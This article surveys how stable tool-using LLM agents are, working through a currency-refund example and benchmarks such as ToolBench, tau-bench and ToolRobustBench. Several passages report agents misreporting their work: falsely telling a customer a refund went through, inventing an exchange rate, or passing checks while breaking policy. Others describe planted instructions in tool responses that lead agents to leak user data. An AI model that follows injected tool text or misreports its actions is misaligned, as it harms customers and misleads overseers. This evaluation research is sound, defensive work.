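# Stability of Tool-Using LLM Agents: Failures in Documentation, Tool Calls and Tool Responses

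## How an agent calls a tool, and what stability means

A tool-integrated agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by repeatedly calling external functions and reading what they return. These functions, called tools, include web searches, database queries, currency converters and payment systems. Tools let a model that could otherwise only write text look up a price or send a customer money, so a mistake can lead to a wrong payment instead of just a wrong sentence. An agent's stability is, roughly, how well it keeps working when something goes wrong in this process, such as when a tool's description leaves out a detail, the model fills in the wrong date, or a service returns a false number.

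### One call, step by step

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request for a tool, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation. The model never receives the tool's code, so it can rely only on what a developer wrote about the tool and what the tool has returned so far.

A single call runs as follows.

1. The developer's software sends the model the user's request together with the tool registry, the set of tools on offer. Each entry holds the tool's documentation: a name, a description in prose and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters with their types and constraints. All this becomes part of the context, the text that the model reads before it produces anything. In the interface that OpenAI's *Function calling* documents, the definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions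 at the head of the context, where they use up space and cost money like any other input. Developers with very many tools can hold some definitions back until the model searches for them.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a call. A call names one tool and gives a value for its parameters, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A parameter is the named slot in the schema; an argument is the value that the model puts in it.
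3. The software reads the call, may check it against the schema, and runs the function.
4. The software appends the tool response, with an identifier that ties it to the call, and sends the whole lengthened context back to the model.
5. The model reads everything again and either makes another call or answers.

The fourth step matters most for what follows because whatever a tool returns, right or wrong, stays in the context, and the agent bases every later decision on it.

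The best-known form of this loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and repeats. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the whole history up to that point. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L is a thought, which adds to the context for the next action but changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation.

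Yao and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples in the prompt and a small Wikipedia interface that could search for a page, look up a string on it or finish with an answer. On Fever, a fact-checking benchmark, ReAct scored 60.9% against 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, where questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, it scored slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues also read 50 failed ReAct trajectories from HotpotQA by hand (a trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, calls and responses on one task). In 23% of them, a search returned empty or useless results and the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action in a loop.

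Researchers disagree about why the prompt helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, to how closely the worked examples resemble the test problem, rather than to alternating thought and action. Swapping in synonyms was enough to disturb the results. That argument is about prompting, though, and the loop itself is still in use. Current interfaces run it without worked examples, and OpenAI writes the tool definitions in a syntax on which it has trained its models.

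The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to tools, so developers don't have to build each connection from scratch. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Anthropic introduced it in 2024. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a host application that runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with the servers that offer tools. The two main messages are `tools/list`, which fetches the registry, and `tools/call`, which runs a tool. The protocol is now widely used. With its July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits.

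That release also removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer use the connection to link one call to the next. If a shopping cart has to persist across calls, a tool returns an identifier for it and the model copies that identifier into each later call. The maintainers prefer this design because it makes the identifier visible to the model, but it also adds an argument that the model can get wrong.

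### A refund in dollars

In an invented example, a customer asks for a refund in dollars, at the exchange rate on the day of purchase six months earlier. The shop's software has put the order record in the agent's context: order A-1047, 80.00 euros, 2 March 2026. One euro was worth 1.10 dollars that day, so the correct refund is 88.00 dollars.

The registry holds three tools. `get_exchange_rate(base, quote, date)` returns the rate on a past day, `get_live_rate(base, quote)` returns the rate at this moment, and `issue_refund(order_id, amount, currency)` sends the money. The documentation of the first might look like this:

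```json
{
  "name": "get_exchange_rate",
  "description": "Returns the exchange rate on a past day, as the number of units of the quote currency that one unit of the base currency bought. For the current rate, use get_live_rate.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "base": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"],
        "description": "The currency to convert from."
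      },
      "quote": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"],
        "description": "The currency to convert into."
      },
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$",
        "description": "The day of the rate, as YYYY-MM-DD."
      }
    },
    "required": ["base", "quote", "date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
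  }
}
```

The `enum` lines limit a currency to one of three codes, the `pattern` line sets the date format, and the last line forbids parameters that the schema does not list. The prose specifies the direction of the rate and when to use the other tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows a good and a poor description of a stock-price tool. The poor one, "Gets the stock price for a ticker," is accurate but omits which markets the tool covers, what currency the price is in and when to call the tool.

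A correct trajectory takes two calls.

| Step | Reason | Act | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order was in euros and the refund is due in dollars at the rate of 2 March. | `get_exchange_rate("EUR", "USD", "2026-03-02")` | `{"rate": 1.10}` |
| 2 | 80.00 × 1.10 = 88.00 | `issue_refund("A-1047", 88.00, "USD")` | `{"status": "refunded"}` |
| 3 | The refund has gone through. | Tell the customer that 88.00 dollars are on the way. | (none) |

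Short as it is, the task can fail at every stage.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The description omits the direction of the rate, and the model asks for dollars to euros. | 72.73 dollars |
| Choice of tool | The model calls `get_live_rate`, and today's rate is 1.15. | 92.00 dollars |
| Arguments | The model swaps day and month and asks for 3 February, when the rate was 1.08. | 86.40 dollars |
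| Arguments | The model refunds 88.00 but leaves the currency as EUR. | 88.00 euros, worth 96.80 dollars at the purchase-day rate |
| Response | The rate service misplaces a decimal point and returns 11.0. | 880.00 dollars |
| Response | The rate service times out. | Nothing, unless the agent tries again or makes up a rate |
| Response | Someone has planted an instruction in the response to refund a different order. | Possibly nothing, while a stranger gets paid |

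The two kinds of call in this example also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent design, separates low-risk, read-only queries from irreversible operations such as payments. The agent can safely request the exchange rate five times, but it can't safely issue the refund twice. Every wrong amount in the table was harmless and could be corrected until the agent called `issue_refund`.

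### Loud errors and silent errors

The timeout differs from most of the other rows because the software can report it. A loud error is a failure that returns a message. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model reads the text "Error: Missing required 'location' parameter", with a field named `is_error` set to true.

An error message helps only if the client, the software around the model, passes it to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover an unknown tool, a malformed request or a fault in the server, and clients may pass these to the model but don't have to. Tool execution errors cover a failed service or an argument that breaks the tool's own rules, and clients should pass these on so that the model can correct the call and try again.

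Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* moved the boundary between protocol errors and tool execution errors. The proposal describes a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. Some servers returned the rejection as a protocol error. The error appeared in the logs, but the client caught it before it reached the model's context, so the model never learned what was wrong. According to the proposal, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, would typically send a date in 2024 and then repeat the identical call three times.

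A silent error is a wrong call or a wrong response that produces a plausible result and no error message. The swapped date is an example. The string `2026-02-03` fits the pattern in the schema as well as `2026-03-02` does, the service has a rate for that day, and the response `{"rate": 1.08}` looks correct. Calling `get_live_rate` is also a silent error. The rate of 11.0 is a borderline case because there is no error message, but anyone who knows roughly what a euro is worth would question it.

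Checking calls against the schema catches only some of this. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the schema, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends a similar setting when a model supplies parameters that do not exist or arguments of the wrong type. These settings constrain only the form of a call. They can't ensure that a purchase date is correct, because no schema records that this customer bought her goods on 2 March. A server can also publish an output schema for the client to check responses against, but that check would accept either 1.08 or 11.0 because both are valid numbers.

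Many recovery schemes also miss this kind of failure, because they respond only to error messages. *EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which an agent whose tool fails during execution picks a different one, up to a fixed number of attempts. An agent that had called `get_live_rate` would never pick another, because that tool ran without an error.

### Defining stability

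Stability is how little an agent's task success and behaviour change when a stage of tool use goes wrong. To measure it, researchers introduce a perturbation, a controlled change to the documentation, the request, the response or the software around them, and compare the agent with itself. If S₀ is the share of tasks that it completes when nothing has gone wrong (its clean success) and Sₚ is the share under perturbation p, then the drop is

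Δₚ = S₀ − Sₚ

and a small drop means a stable agent. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, who test documentation, calls and responses in turn, report differences of this kind.

The definition includes behaviour because the drop can miss many changes in what an agent does. For example, an agent may rightly retry a call after a timeout, or it may mistakenly send a second 88.00 dollars when it never receives the confirmation in step 2. A comparison is fair only if the perturbation is recoverable, meaning that at least one way to reach the correct answer remains. If no source of historical rates is working, the agent can do no better than withhold the refund and explain why, and it would be odd to count that as instability.

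Capability, as distinct from stability, is how much an agent gets done under good conditions, which clean success measures. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks undisturbed and 60 under perturbation, while another completes 50 and 48. The second is far more stable, but most people would still choose the first. An agent that fails every task is perfectly stable by this formula, so a drop means little without the clean success rate.

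Stability also differs from run-to-run variation, the tendency of an agent to act differently on identical input. A model normally draws each piece of text at random from a range of likely continuations, so it may choose the right tool in one run and the wrong one in the next. Xu lists this sampling, along with tool failures, as a reason why agent results are hard to reproduce. Xiong and colleagues set the temperature, which governs the randomness, to zero. Without such a control, or many repeated runs, a test of stability can fail to distinguish random variation from the effect of a perturbation. If an agent gets the refund right in eight out of ten unperturbed runs, a single failure after a perturbation doesn't show that the perturbation caused it.

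Security is the hardest to separate from stability, and Xiong and colleagues do not try to, since they include hostile tool responses in their stability tests. There is a case for this, because planted instructions and accidental errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, both reach the agent through tool responses. But an attacker picks the wording, watches what works and tries again, so an agent's record against accidental faults is a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks. Security also needs a different measure of success. An agent could refund exactly 88.00 dollars to the right customer but also obey a poisoned response and send her home address to a stranger. A test that measures only task success would count this as a pass.

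## Why a final success rate hides failures inside a tool call

Most published results for tool-using agents are clean success rates, which show whether an agent can do the job at all. But if an agent gets 70 of 100 refunds right, the success rate doesn't show where the other 30 went wrong or how many of the 70 were right by luck.

### What three common benchmarks score

ToolBench, released in 2023, takes its tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. Its test set has 1,200 queries and 3,225 callable tools, and a language model judges whether the agent completed each task. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. In *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) instead had experts mark the tools that each ToolBench task requires, and counted a success when the agent had used all of them. Success rates on ToolBench can therefore measure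 different things in different papers. Taken literally, this second rule would pass an agent that called `get_exchange_rate` for the wrong day.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) grades the function calls themselves. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports that BFCL covered serial calls, parallel calls and longer agent tasks by 2025, but that it has no controlled perturbations. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents to deal with users over several turns, uses the multi-turn part of BFCL's third version.

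Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, compare databases instead. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database is identical to the one correct final state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information that the customer needed. In one of the 115 retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can do only one or the other. She wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both savings. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". It can make any number of lookups along the way, right or wrong, without affecting r. The benchmark's successor,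 τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can call tools too, as happens in technical support.

Checking the database can catch false claims of success that a model judge misses. For example, an agent may tell a customer that her refund is on the way when it never called `issue_refund`. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and reports that LLM judges fail to recognise it, whereas τ²-bench's labels don't depend on the agent's wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) chose τ-bench partly because comparing databases requires no subjective judgment.

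### What these scores leave out

Many of ToolBench's tools don't work, and researchers have dealt with this in two ways. StableToolBench, a 2024 variant, replaces the live services with simulated ones. Xiong and colleagues worried that the quality of simulated responses would affect the results, so they removed the broken tools instead. They had GPT-4o write a request for each tool, sent it, and discarded any tool whose response contained text such as "404", "unauthorized" or "disabled for your subscription". That left 1,067 tools and 212 of the original 1,200 queries. Both approaches make comparisons between models fairer, since an agent shouldn't lose points because a server is down. But the resulting scores only measure how well an agent performs when its tools always respond.

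The scores also combine all the stages into one number. Every wrong refund in the earlier table, from 72.73 to 880.00 dollars, would score zero on τ-bench, although the cause was a vague description in one case, a swapped date in another and a faulty service in a third. A developer who sees only the zeros can't tell whether to rewrite the documentation or check the arguments or the responses. Zheng and colleagues observe that even the visible error can point to the wrong stage, because wrong arguments sometimes result from choosing the wrong tool.

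Yao and colleagues warn that even an episode scored as a success, with a reward of 1, may not have gone well. For example, an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tried to measure how often a successful run hides a failure. The study ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, four times per task, and used GPT-5 to check each transcript. Four of the checks that could disqualify a success concern procedure: whether the agent followed policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. Two more cover the customer's stated wishes and questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check.

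That range calls for caution because one misquoted rule is enough to disqualify a success, GPT-5 graded its own transcripts along with the others, and some violations don't involve tools. Cao and colleagues read 131 cases by hand and traced some of the problems to τ-bench itself, including quirks of the simulated customer that produced accidental successes. Still, even the lowest figure would mean that more than a quarter of one model's successes were flawed.

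A final success rate also misses harm that doesn't stop the agent from completing the task. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, hostile tool responses got agents to hand over user data with little effect on completion. Some benchmarks check for side effects. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox looks for forbidden events and AppWorld looks for unintended changes. τ-bench's exact match would catch a second refund but not the leaked home address from the earlier example, because only the refund changes the shop's database.

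### Two designs that test one stage at a time

Xiong and colleagues built three tests from their 212 queries and ran them on nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and InternLM2.5. These models are now old, so the results are more dated than the method.

For the documentation test, they had a GPT-4 model fill the gaps in ToolBench's descriptions to make a complete version. They then removed the descriptions of what the tools do, the parameter descriptions, or all of the documentation.

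To test calls, the researchers started with trajectories that had led to correct results with full documentation. They cut each one off partway and appended a faulty step together with the response it produced. The step was a call to an irrelevant tool, a call with no arguments, a call with a wrong parameter name or a call with a wrong value. The agent under test had to continue from there. This yielded 176 trajectories, which the researchers resampled to get 200.

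The test of tool responses cut off successful trajectories in the same way and inserted a hostile instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the last response.

Planting the fault ensures that every agent encounters it, which makes their results easier to compare. But it also means that the tool-call test measures how well an agent recovers from a mistake, not how often it makes one. The baseline also shifts, probably because the histories come from successful runs. GPT-4o completed 64.9% of the queries from scratch, but 84.2% when it continued from the unperturbed histories in the wrong-tool test. Each perturbed figure is therefore comparable only with the baseline from the same test.

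ToolRobustBench gives up some realism for control. Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 small tools that run locally and always return the same output for the same arguments, and sampled 16 for the main experiment. Each task needs one tool call. In one task, a user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The agent has to choose `calculate_route` over the similar `estimate_travel_time`, fill in three arguments and get the correct result, a 9 km route that takes 22 minutes. Each clean task has only one correct tool, set of arguments and result, so a program can score the agent without a judge.

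The perturbations fall into four families with 14 subtypes between them. The refund examples here are invented.

| Family | Subtypes | What it could look like in the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Changed names; vaguer descriptions; tools that resemble each other | `get_exchange_rate` appears under an internal code name |
| User intent | Indirect wording; missing details; distractions; conflicting wishes | The customer asks for dollars and later mentions euros |
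| Tool output | Changed structure; missing evidence; corrupted values; competing candidates | The response contains two rates, one of them for another day |
| Runtime environment | Unavailable service; variable behaviour; unclear failure messages | The service times out after sending part of the response |

For interface and user-intent perturbations, the program scores the call itself. For the other two families, the agent makes its call, receives the altered output or feedback, and must work out the correct result. In the runtime tests, the agent must also judge whether the call failed, why, and whether to retry.

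Each of the 14 subtypes has a light, a medium and a heavy version. Every model attempted the same 48 starting tasks under each version, and also attempted them unperturbed four times, once for each family. With seven models, that makes 7 × [(4 × 48) + (14 × 3 × 48)] = 15,456 records.

### Clean success, robust success and drop

Zheng and colleagues' measures refine the simple drop defined earlier. Let S(D) be the share of tasks in a set D on which a model succeeds. Then for each perturbation family f,

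Clean = S(D_clean)

Robust_f = [S(D_f,light) + S(D_f,medium) + S(D_f,heavy)] / 3

Drop_f = Clean − Robust_f

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, succeeded on all 192 of its clean records, a clean success of 1.000. Under light, medium and heavy changes to tool output, it scored 0.661, 0.625 and 0.417. Its robust success for that family of changes is the mean of the three scores, 0.568, and its drop from clean success is 0.432.

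Averaged over the seven models, the results are as follows.

| Condition | Mean success | Drop from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.979 | |
| Tool interface | 0.918 | 0.061 |
| User intent | 0.773 | 0.206 |
| Runtime environment | 0.688 | 0.291 |
| Tool output | 0.455 | 0.524 |

No model reached 0.60 when the tool output was faulty, and the average over all families fell from 0.869 under light perturbations to 0.491 under heavy ones. A reader who saw only the first row would have concluded that these models had more or less mastered the tools.

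The output figure somewhat overstates the problem because some of those tasks were not recoverable. In one of the four output subtypes, the response lacks some of the evidence, and average success was 0.142. A human annotator reviewed 20 heavy cases of this subtype and found the answer at least partly recoverable in only seven. Excluding the subtype would raise the output family's average to about 0.56, which is still the lowest of the four families.

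The drop also depends on which clean runs it is measured from. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a robust success of 0.319 on tool output. Measured from its average success over the four clean sets, 0.927, the drop is 0.608, which makes the model look much less stable than Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the clean set for the output family alone, it succeeded on only 36 of 48 tasks, or 0.750. Measured from there, the drop is 0.431, practically the same as Claude's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is certainly worse than Claude at this part of the benchmark, but much of the gap was there before the perturbations.

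### Rankings that change under perturbation

In ToolRobustBench, perturbations lower some agents' success more than others', so developers can't choose agents by clean success alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen-Plus all have a perfect clean score, but their averages over the four perturbation families are 0.766, 0.749 and 0.706. GPT-5.4-mini has a lower clean score of 0.984, but its average under perturbation is 0.712, slightly higher than Qwen-Plus's. The ranking also depends on the perturbation family. DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes second of the seven agents on interface changes and last on faulty output.

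Xiong and colleagues also found ranking changes. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from third of the nine models with full documentation (63.8%) to fifth with none (57.9%), behind the larger Llama-3.1 (58.3%) and InternLM2.5 (58.1%). This is weak evidence because one query out of 212 is worth almost half a percentage point, so about one query separated these three models both with and without documentation. For comparison, when Huang and colleagues shortened the wording of users' requests, GPT-3.5's success fell from 54.0% to 49.5% on 200 tasks, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

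A stronger example comes from Xiong and colleagues' test with planted calls to the wrong tool. Without these calls, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored 81.8% and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 73.1%. With them, Llama fell to 72.9% while Qwen stayed at 73.1%. A developer who expects agents to pick the wrong tool occasionally would have had no reason to prefer Llama, despite its higher score without the planted errors.

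### Counting only successes with a valid trajectory

One way to deal with lucky successes is to check the steps as well as the outcome. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, a framework that adds noise to existing benchmarks, define a stability-gated success:

gated success = I_task × I_traj, where I_traj = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_T

I_task is 1 if the final outcome is correct. Each Iᵢ is 1 if step i is valid and consistent with the task, and 0 if the noise has misled the agent. A single invalid step therefore makes the product zero.

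Suppose the rate service returns 11.0 instead of 1.10. The agent rightly rejects the number, but instead of requesting it again, it makes up a rate of 1.10, which happens to be correct, and refunds $88.00. The outcome is right, so I_task = 1. Of the three steps (requesting the rate, inventing one, issuing the refund), the second is invalid, so I_traj = 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The gated success is 0, whereas an ordinary success rate would count the task as successful.

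This rule can be too strict. Suppose a misleading response leads an agent to request the rate for 3 February, but it then notices the mistake, requests the rate for 2 March and refunds the right amount. If the first request counts as invalid, this agent also gets 0, the same as the one that guessed. That is odd for a measure of stability, since catching one's own mistakes is a large part of being stable. Somebody also has to decide which steps are valid, and for open-ended tasks that usually means using the kind of judge that a database check avoids. Wang and colleagues themselves use average task success over four runs as their primary measure.

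### Repeated runs

Running each task once doesn't show whether an agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, or has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task. The difference matters a lot to a shop, which could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, while the second might fail any customer.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this in τ-bench. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then

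pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and both values are then averaged over all tasks. Pass^k estimates the chance that k runs all succeed. Pass@k, an older measure from code generation, estimates the chance that at least one of them does. For an agent that gets the refund right in 8 of 10 runs, pass^4 is 70/210, or about 0.33, while pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures any four runs include a success. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one. A customer gets only one refund, so pass^k is the better guide here.

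GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Newer models do better but are still inconsistent. In Cao and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 had a success rate of 79% in the same domain, a pass@4 of 92% and a pass^4 of 58%. When they also required every success to pass their procedural checks, pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24% across the models, and the ranking changed. Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated customer, which words the same request differently each time, so pass^k doesn't measure the agent's randomness alone.

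Huang and colleagues' 2024 study, an early attempt to measure consistency in tool use, shows how easily repeated runs can inflate a score. They ran 200 ToolBench tasks three times with the same settings and counted how many previously failed tasks each new run solved. GPT-4o solved 101 tasks in the first run, 8 more in the second and 7 more in the third. For one version of GPT-3.5, the counts were 83, 20 and 8. For Mixtral-8x7B, the paper's text gives a first-run count of 57, but its table gives 10.

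The study's headline success rates appear to be pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts, because the counts in the table add up to the same rates. GPT-4o's counts total 116 of 200 tasks, or 58.0%, which is the rate reported for it in the main comparison. The totals also match for the other models that can be checked, including Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4o solved 50.5% of the tasks on its first attempt.

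## Missing and misleading tool documentation, and how it is repaired

An agent can go wrong before it makes any call, when it reads the documentation. It has to guess what the developer left out and rely on the rest, even where it is wrong.

### What the model has to guess

The documentation of `get_exchange_rate` shown earlier is unusually complete. Suppose the developer had supplied only the tool's name, three parameters that accept any text, and the description "Gets an exchange rate". A model would probably still put EUR in the first parameter and USD in the second, because "base" and "quote" have fixed meanings in currency trading. But if the developer had named those parameters `cur1` and `cur2`, the model could not tell the direction of the rate from the documentation.

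Other gaps in the refund example work the same way.

| Missing detail | What the model has to guess | Result of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the rate | Whether the tool converts from `cur1` to `cur2` or the other way round | A rate of 0.9091 and a refund of 72.73 dollars |
| Date format | Whether the tool reads 02/03/2026 as 2 March or 3 February | The February rate and a refund of 86.40 dollars |
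| Unit of `amount` | Whether `issue_refund` counts in dollars or cents | A refund of 88 cents, or of 8,800 dollars |
| Days covered | Whether the tool has rates for weekends | An error, or Friday's rate with no notice |
| When to use the tool | Which of the two rate tools covers past days | Today's rate and a refund of 92.00 dollars |

A wrong date format wastes only one call if the service rejects it with an error message that gives the right format. A wrong direction or unit produces no error message, and only the written description in the documentation can prevent it, because a schema that enforces the date format still accepts both 88 and 8,800.

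*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tool that looks up when a scientific work appeared. The tool needs the work's full title, but its description omitted this. When asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, an agent entered the common name, "Law of Universal Gravitation". After "full title" was added to the description, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and the call succeeded.

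### How much the descriptions are worth

Xiong and colleagues removed the descriptions in stages and tested nine models on the same 212 ToolBench queries at each stage. The figures are percentages of queries completed.

| Model | Full documentation | No function descriptions | No parameter descriptions | No documentation | Drop from full to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 2.5 |
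| GPT-4o-mini | 64.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 51.1 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 46.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 62.0 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 51.4 | 52.9 | 48.7 | 45.6 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 63.3 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 58.3 | 5.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 55.6 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 6.3 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 63.2 | 61.8 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 5.1 |

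Every model did worse without documentation, but the average loss was only about five points, or roughly ten queries. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the better models work out what a tool does from its name and parameter names. The test may also understate the problem. An agent in a ReAct loop can learn from error messages what should have been in the documentation. When the researchers removed broken tools from ToolBench, they kept tools that GPT-4o had managed to call, so they may also have removed some of the tools that most needed good documentation.

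Missing parameter descriptions did more damage than missing function descriptions in eight of the nine models, by up to 4.7 points. In GPT-4o, missing function descriptions did more damage, by 0.3 points. The overall pattern makes sense because a model can infer what `get_exchange_rate` does from its name, but not what format a parameter called `date` requires.

In a few cases, models did better with less documentation. The larger Qwen2.5 scored lower with only the parameter descriptions missing (54.9%) than with no documentation at all (56.9%), and so did the larger InternLM2.5. The smaller Llama-3.1 did better without function descriptions than with full documentation. Partial documentation may mislead a model, for instance by leading it to choose a tool whose parameters it then can't fill in correctly. But two points on 212 queries is about four queries, so chance is at least as good an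 explanation.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that open-source models are more vulnerable to incomplete documentation than proprietary ones, but their figures support this only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5-Turbo, also proprietary, lost 5.9 points, which is more than five of the six open models did.

### Defects in published tools

Developers can find poor documentation without an experiment, by comparing a tool's description with its code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for tools from 10,831 public MCP servers, gathered in March 2025. GPT-4o-mini compared each description with the code, listed the problems and grouped similar ones together. This produced 18 types of defect under four headings: accuracy (whether the description matches the code), functionality (whether it is clear what the tool does and when to use it), completeness and conciseness.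 The most common types are below, along with two less common gaps that matter for the refund.

| Defect | Heading | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | Functionality | 7,894 | 73% |
| Confusing description of the function | Functionality | 3,572 | 33% |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | Accuracy | 3,449 | 32% |
| No description of what the tool returns | Completeness | 3,093 | 29% |
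| No indication of when to use the tool | Functionality | 2,972 | 27% |
| Irrelevant details | Conciseness | 2,904 | 27% |
| No description of a parameter | Completeness | 1,285 | 12% |
| Side effects left out | Completeness | 773 | 7% |

The 73% is less serious than it sounds, because generic tool names such as `read_file`, which many developers use, cause trouble only when an agent connects to several servers that use the same name. Wrong parameter meanings are more worrying because, unlike a missing description, they give a model no reason to be cautious. If the documentation of `issue_refund` gave the amount in dollars while the code counted in cents, a careful model would send 88.00 for every $88 refund, and each customer would get 88 cents.

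The counts are estimates, since a fairly weak model made the comparisons and nobody ran the tools. They also come from a single snapshot, so they can't show how often descriptions fall out of date as the code changes.

Research benchmarks have similar gaps. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 datasets, including ToolBench and τ-bench, and identified 17 kinds of information that it can contain. All 14 datasets give a tool's name and function, and 12 describe the parameters. Only five describe what the tool returns, four include an example of a call, and two include restrictions on when an agent may call the tool. The schemas can also be wrong. Before running their own tests, Guo and colleagues had to correct some schemas in StableToolBench that omitted required parameters, listed parameters that the service rejected, or gave the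 wrong types. An agent that followed such a schema exactly would fail and lose points.

### Which tool the model picks

Wang and colleagues also tested whether these defects change a model's choice of tool. For ten kinds of server, they had a model write alternative descriptions of the same code that did well or badly under one of the four headings. They sent GPT-4o-mini 100 queries for each kind of server, ranging from "Read file" to requests that gave a full path and a reason. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that GPT-4o-mini had to choose using only the descriptions.

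| Heading | Picked when done well | Picked when done badly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

A clear statement of purpose mattered most on the vaguest queries, where it made a difference of 14.2 points, compared with 9.5 on the most detailed. Completeness mattered more as queries became more detailed, with the difference rising from 3.6 points to 8.3, probably because a detailed query gives the model more to match against a list of parameters.

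In a second test, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini picked the rewritten server 72% of the time on average, compared with 20% under an even split. That comparison overstates the gain somewhat, because nobody measured how often the model picked the same server before the rewrite. The random identifiers probably also add to the effect, since a real agent can also use the server's name to choose.

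These figures measure popularity, not accuracy. Any of the five servers could have done the job, so an agent that picks the best-described one is no more likely to succeed. The experiment does show that wording alone can decide which tool runs, which is equally useful to honest and dishonest developers.

### Shortening the documentation

EASYTOOL, a 2024 pipeline from Yuan and colleagues, was one of the earlier automatic methods for repairing documentation. It gives a language model the original documentation and a fixed template, and the model condenses the text into a short, uniform instruction for each tool. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this reduced the average length from 153 tokens to 83 (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and took about 14 seconds per tool. Unlike most later methods, EASYTOOL doesn't require running the tool or the agent.

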